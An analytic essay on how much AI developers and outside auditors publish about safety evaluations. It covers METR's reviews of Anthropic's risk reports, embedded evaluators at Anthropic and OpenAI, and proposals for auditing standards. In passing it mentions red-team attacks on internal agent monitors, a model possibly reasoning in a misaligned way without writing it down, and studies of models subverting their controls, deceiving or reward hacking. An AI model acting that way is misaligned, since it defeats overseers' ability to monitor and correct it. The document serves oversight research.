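### How much developers should publish

The argument for publishing more is that outsiders can find faults in a test only if they know how it worked. McCaslin and colleagues compare AI with industries in which companies misled the public about safety. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, which exposed many patients to a substantial risk of heart problems. In a more ordinary case, SecureBio learned something new by retesting OpenAI's o3, although OpenAI had concealed nothing. Batalis recommends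 asking what the researchers measured in any experiment and which claims the measurement supports, and a reader who has only a score cannot answer either question.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company does not publish everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

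Such an arrangement works better if readers know where material is missing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold some test content. Other people can repeat a successful jailbreak, and questions and answers about weapons may teach someone to make them. The AAIMES Network's Canadian post recommends sharing such material only with vetted recipients who need it. Evaluators can still tell the public how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps show synthetic examples.

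A judge's overall error rates would be of little use to an attacker. A breakdown by language or topic could be more sensitive if the company also uses the judge as a live filter, because a high miss rate in one category would show attackers where to try. The company could publish the overall rates and give the breakdown to an outside evaluator, who could confirm that it supports the claim. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this kind of third-party statement for any detail too dangerous to publish.

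Contamination is a reason to keep test items private, but not to hide how many there are or how the developer chose them. According to the Canadian post, developers should withhold a large proportion of a test set because other companies could use published items to generate similar training data. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one example carries much less risk than publishing the whole set. A developer can still train on its own private test, so an impartial organisation needs to hold some of the items instead.

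Limited money and time are a stronger objection to collecting evidence than to publishing it. Developers write their reports under commercial deadlines, and the International Network leaves open what evaluators with limited resources should do first. Collecting clinicians' labels takes money and time. But the invented developer already knows how many scenarios it used, how many times it ran each one and which judge labelled the responses. If it never checked the judge against clinicians, it can disclose that in a sentence.

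The risk of checklist compliance is harder to dismiss, because it does affect error rates. The AAIMES Network's Canadian post warns that rigid standards may encourage companies to game them. A developer that has to publish its judge's sensitivity could validate the judge on blatantly dangerous responses and report 99%, which would be true but misleading. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish how it chose the responses and how many were unsafe. It could also have someone else choose them.

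The invented developer could publish a useful account of its test in four sentences. One named LLM judge labelled five responses to each of 200 scenarios that staff had written by hand. The judge flagged 20 of the 1,000 responses, and those 20 came from 12 scenarios. Clinicians checked 300 responses chosen at random and called 9 unsafe, 6 of which the judge had flagged. Nobody has compared the scenarios or the results with real conversations. This account would reveal no test items and give an attacker nothing to use, but a reader could see that the judge's 2% rate is probably too low and that the developer has no evidence about people in distress.

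## What outside auditors can check and what they should publish

Readers of the hypothetical developer's four-sentence account could not check whether the clinicians had relevant training, whether the 300 responses were really a random sample, or whether the developer had run the test before and got a worse result. An outside auditor could check these things, but only if the developer allowed the right kind of work.

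### Four kinds of outside work

| Work | What an auditor could do for the invented chatbot | Inferences the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the argument | Compare the claim in the system card with the evidence the developer cites for it | Can expose a gap in any of the four, but cannot confirm that any of them holds |
| Re-analysing the data | Have other clinicians relabel the 1,000 responses, and recalculate the interval | Scoring, and part of generalization |
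| Running new tests | Write new scenarios and label the responses with a different judge | Generalization, and extrapolation if the tests resemble real use |
| Observing practice from inside | Sample real conversations, check which customers have the filter on, and read the records of the release decision | Extrapolation and decision |

Reading the validity argument is the easiest check, and an auditor needs no data to notice that a step is missing. New tests can reveal faults that the company's own records don't show. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. A monitor labels an agent's actions much as an LLM judge labels responses, so attacking it is a way to find actions that it should flag but doesn't.

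Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but some faults are visible only from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs.

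### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk since 2025, mostly by reading them and asking for more evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests, and its staff answered questions in interviews. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's argument. It thought Opus 4 might reason in a misaligned way on simple matters without writing that reasoning down, so Anthropic may have been too confident in its monitoring.

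An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report between the two versions. The revisions improved the argument, but the published review therefore gave less evidence of how well Anthropic had reasoned before anyone checked its work.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found faults in the survey that affect each of Kane's inferences.

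The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have ticked the same box, so the answers could not support a conclusion that the chance was "very low".

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. When Anthropic followed up, four of them said the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never answered directly. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. This is a scoring error because it counts a missing answer as a "no".

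The follow-up also weakens generalization. A quarter of the employees changed their answers when Anthropic asked again, so the answers were not very stable. Anthropic asked again only where the first answer implied more risk, so any change was likely to make the model look safer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

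On extrapolation, METR doubted that employees can judge a model's abilities accurately. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of surveys that rely on such judgements. It also objected to inferring the risk rating from the survey. Ruling out full automation was not enough, it argued, because AI could speed up research dramatically and dangerously while people still chose the direction of the research.

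METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was probably true, but Anthropic had not shown it, and readers would not have learned this if METR had published only that it agreed.

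METR wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second review drops the objection about the missing answer. METR (2026) published both so that readers can see the problem and the correction, and it recommends the original.

In November, METR reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low,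 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. METR could show what was missing because it had the figures and could redo the calculation. Someone who read only the public report would have had no reason to check how close the estimate was.

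### Evaluators move inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Evaluators who work inside a company on these terms are called embedded evaluators. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. The same month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. A company could meet that deadline by signing a contract, before its auditor has checked anything.

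Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. It can no longer veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic held a veto over METR's earlier reviews, but METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing from its reviews of the February report or the August section on misalignment.

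The first large product of deeper access was METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

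METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public received the report's conclusion without most of its support. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Inside access doesn't always lead to redaction on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

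OpenAI began with narrower projects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

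Transluce's task is closest to checking a validity argument. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations to learn how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI decides on each request for further access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but considers them well short of Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may also prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

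### What auditors should disclose

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a broader system, with four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest level.

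For advanced AI in general, Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they equate with the best current practice. They want the leading companies to soon reach level 2, which requires more confidential evidence and less reliance on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The table compares both proposals with the terms that Apollo and Transluce negotiated at OpenAI.

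| | AI Evaluator Forum letter | Brundage and colleagues | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Evaluators disclose what access they had and on what terms | The report gives its scope and assurance level | Apollo can explain the limits on its work; Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI approved or declined |
| Methods | Evaluators publish methods, findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction | The report gives its reasoning, and its conclusions carry the conditions under which they hold | Apollo will publish its methods and the questions it could not assess; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
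| Independence | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on findings | Auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff |
| Disagreement | Evaluators may report how they differ from one another and from company staff | Companies may correct factual errors but not influence conclusions | Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions; Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |

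GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. It proposes starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and model alignment. Regular assessment matters because an update can make an audit out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion lapse automatically once a key assumption behind it no longer holds.

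Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants, and adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take away any power it has.

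METR's published criticism of the February survey suggests that these ties have not kept it quiet, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the November study. But METR can only publish, whereas a bank's supervisor can use state power. The Belfer Center found that companies seldom respond visibly to what outside evaluators publish.

### Confidential verdicts or open evidence

Auditors disagree about what their main product should be. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors use confidential evidence to verify companies' claims. This suits Kane's method, because the company must commit to a claim before anyone tests it.

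Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To verify the claim about internal use, Apollo would need to know how often its search detects an actual attempt. Suppose the search finds 80% of attempts, each independently. It would miss a single attempt 20% of the time, but if there had been three, it would miss all of them only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Readers could not see that difference in a report that only marked the claim "verified".

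The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the science is too immature for audits of this kind, and that the evidence itself should be open. METR's experience at Anthropic gives her argument some support, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were very unsure which was right. Financial auditors can check a company's books against established accounting rules, but nobody has equivalent rules for deciding whether a model has hidden aims. A verdict may therefore reflect one team's reading of evidence that another team would read differently.

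Brundage and colleagues reply that much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. If Anthropic is right that its redacted evidence would help competitors move faster, publishing it could increase the danger the audit was meant to assess. Published evidence also has to be complete. Publishing the transcripts from Anthropic's first search for cyber incidents would not have revealed what that search had missed.

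Cotra's objection is much stronger for some claims than for others. Checking whether the filters were on during Anthropic's 133 million contractor exchanges requires access to records but no new science, so a confidential check with a public yes or no would be useful. But for a claim that a model has no hidden aims, auditors should publish as much evidence as they safely can, along with the interpretations they considered, rather than a single verdict.

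The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, separately objects that access alone is not evidence. An evaluator could spend months in a company's offices and leave with little more than an impression that the staff are careful. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's arrangement with Anthropic that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

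Supporters of embedding can accept this, since Apollo argues that access is necessary, not that it is enough. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI enforces this distinction by barring Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true but unwelcome statement by declining to attest to it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

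Auditors of the invented chatbot would give readers evidence if they wrote, "We drew 500 conversations at random from last month's logs, and our clinicians called 19 unsafe." Readers would learn almost nothing from "we had full access to the company's systems." The details about sampling and review would also let another auditor repeat the work.

### How reliable the auditors are

Auditors, like clinicians and LLM judges, read complicated material and assign it to categories, so the same questions apply to them. METR's review of the February report rates five claims by the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agrees. It does not report how often two reviewers working separately would give the same ratings. None of the five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for measuring this either.

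METR's agreement with Anthropic's overall conclusions is little evidence of METR's reliability. METR agreed that the risk was low or very low in its 2025 review, its March 2026 review of the report on Opus 4.6, and both of its reviews on automated research. If the risk was low each time, an auditor that approved everything would have the same record. METR's detailed objections are better evidence that it reads critically, but readers can't tell from them how many faults it misses.

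Auditing organisations could measure how accurately their reviewers spot faults by giving them a report with planted errors, such as a missing answer counted as a "no" or an interval calculated as if repeated responses were independent. The share of planted errors that reviewers found would be their sensitivity, and the share of sound passages they marked as faulty would be their false alarm rate. One such exercise would give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who finds 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

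Two auditors who review the same report separately can also estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 genuine faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second auditor found half of the faults the first one found, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain unfound. The estimate will be too low if both auditors looked in the same obvious places, as they might if they had similar training or saw only what the company chose to show them. For the same reason, agreement between two auditors is weaker evidence when they share sources and assumptions.

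METR's November study reports more of the uncertainty in its results than a list of ratings can. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and reasonable changes to the method produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which is outside the main analysis's interval. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

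Two competent auditors could therefore have studied the same data and reported 1.4 and 1.9 without either making a mistake. Their disagreement would show that the answer depends on which models belong in the comparison, and that the 95% interval from either analysis understated the uncertainty. A company that hired only one of them would not have learned this. According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff on the study supported the estimate of about two. Auditing organisations could make such differences more useful by publishing how many people dissented, what figures they preferred and why.

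A disagreement can also come from different evidence or different values, and the remedy depends on which it is. Auditors should therefore record a separate judgement on each inference before they see one another's work. Suppose two auditors of the invented chatbot have clinicians relabel the same 1,000 responses, and one reports an unsafe rate of 2% and the other 4%. They disagree about scoring, and can settle much of it by comparing the responses the clinicians labelled differently. If both find 3% but only one would release the chatbot, they disagree about how much harm is acceptable. More labels won't resolve that, so the company should publish both recommendations with the reasons for each.
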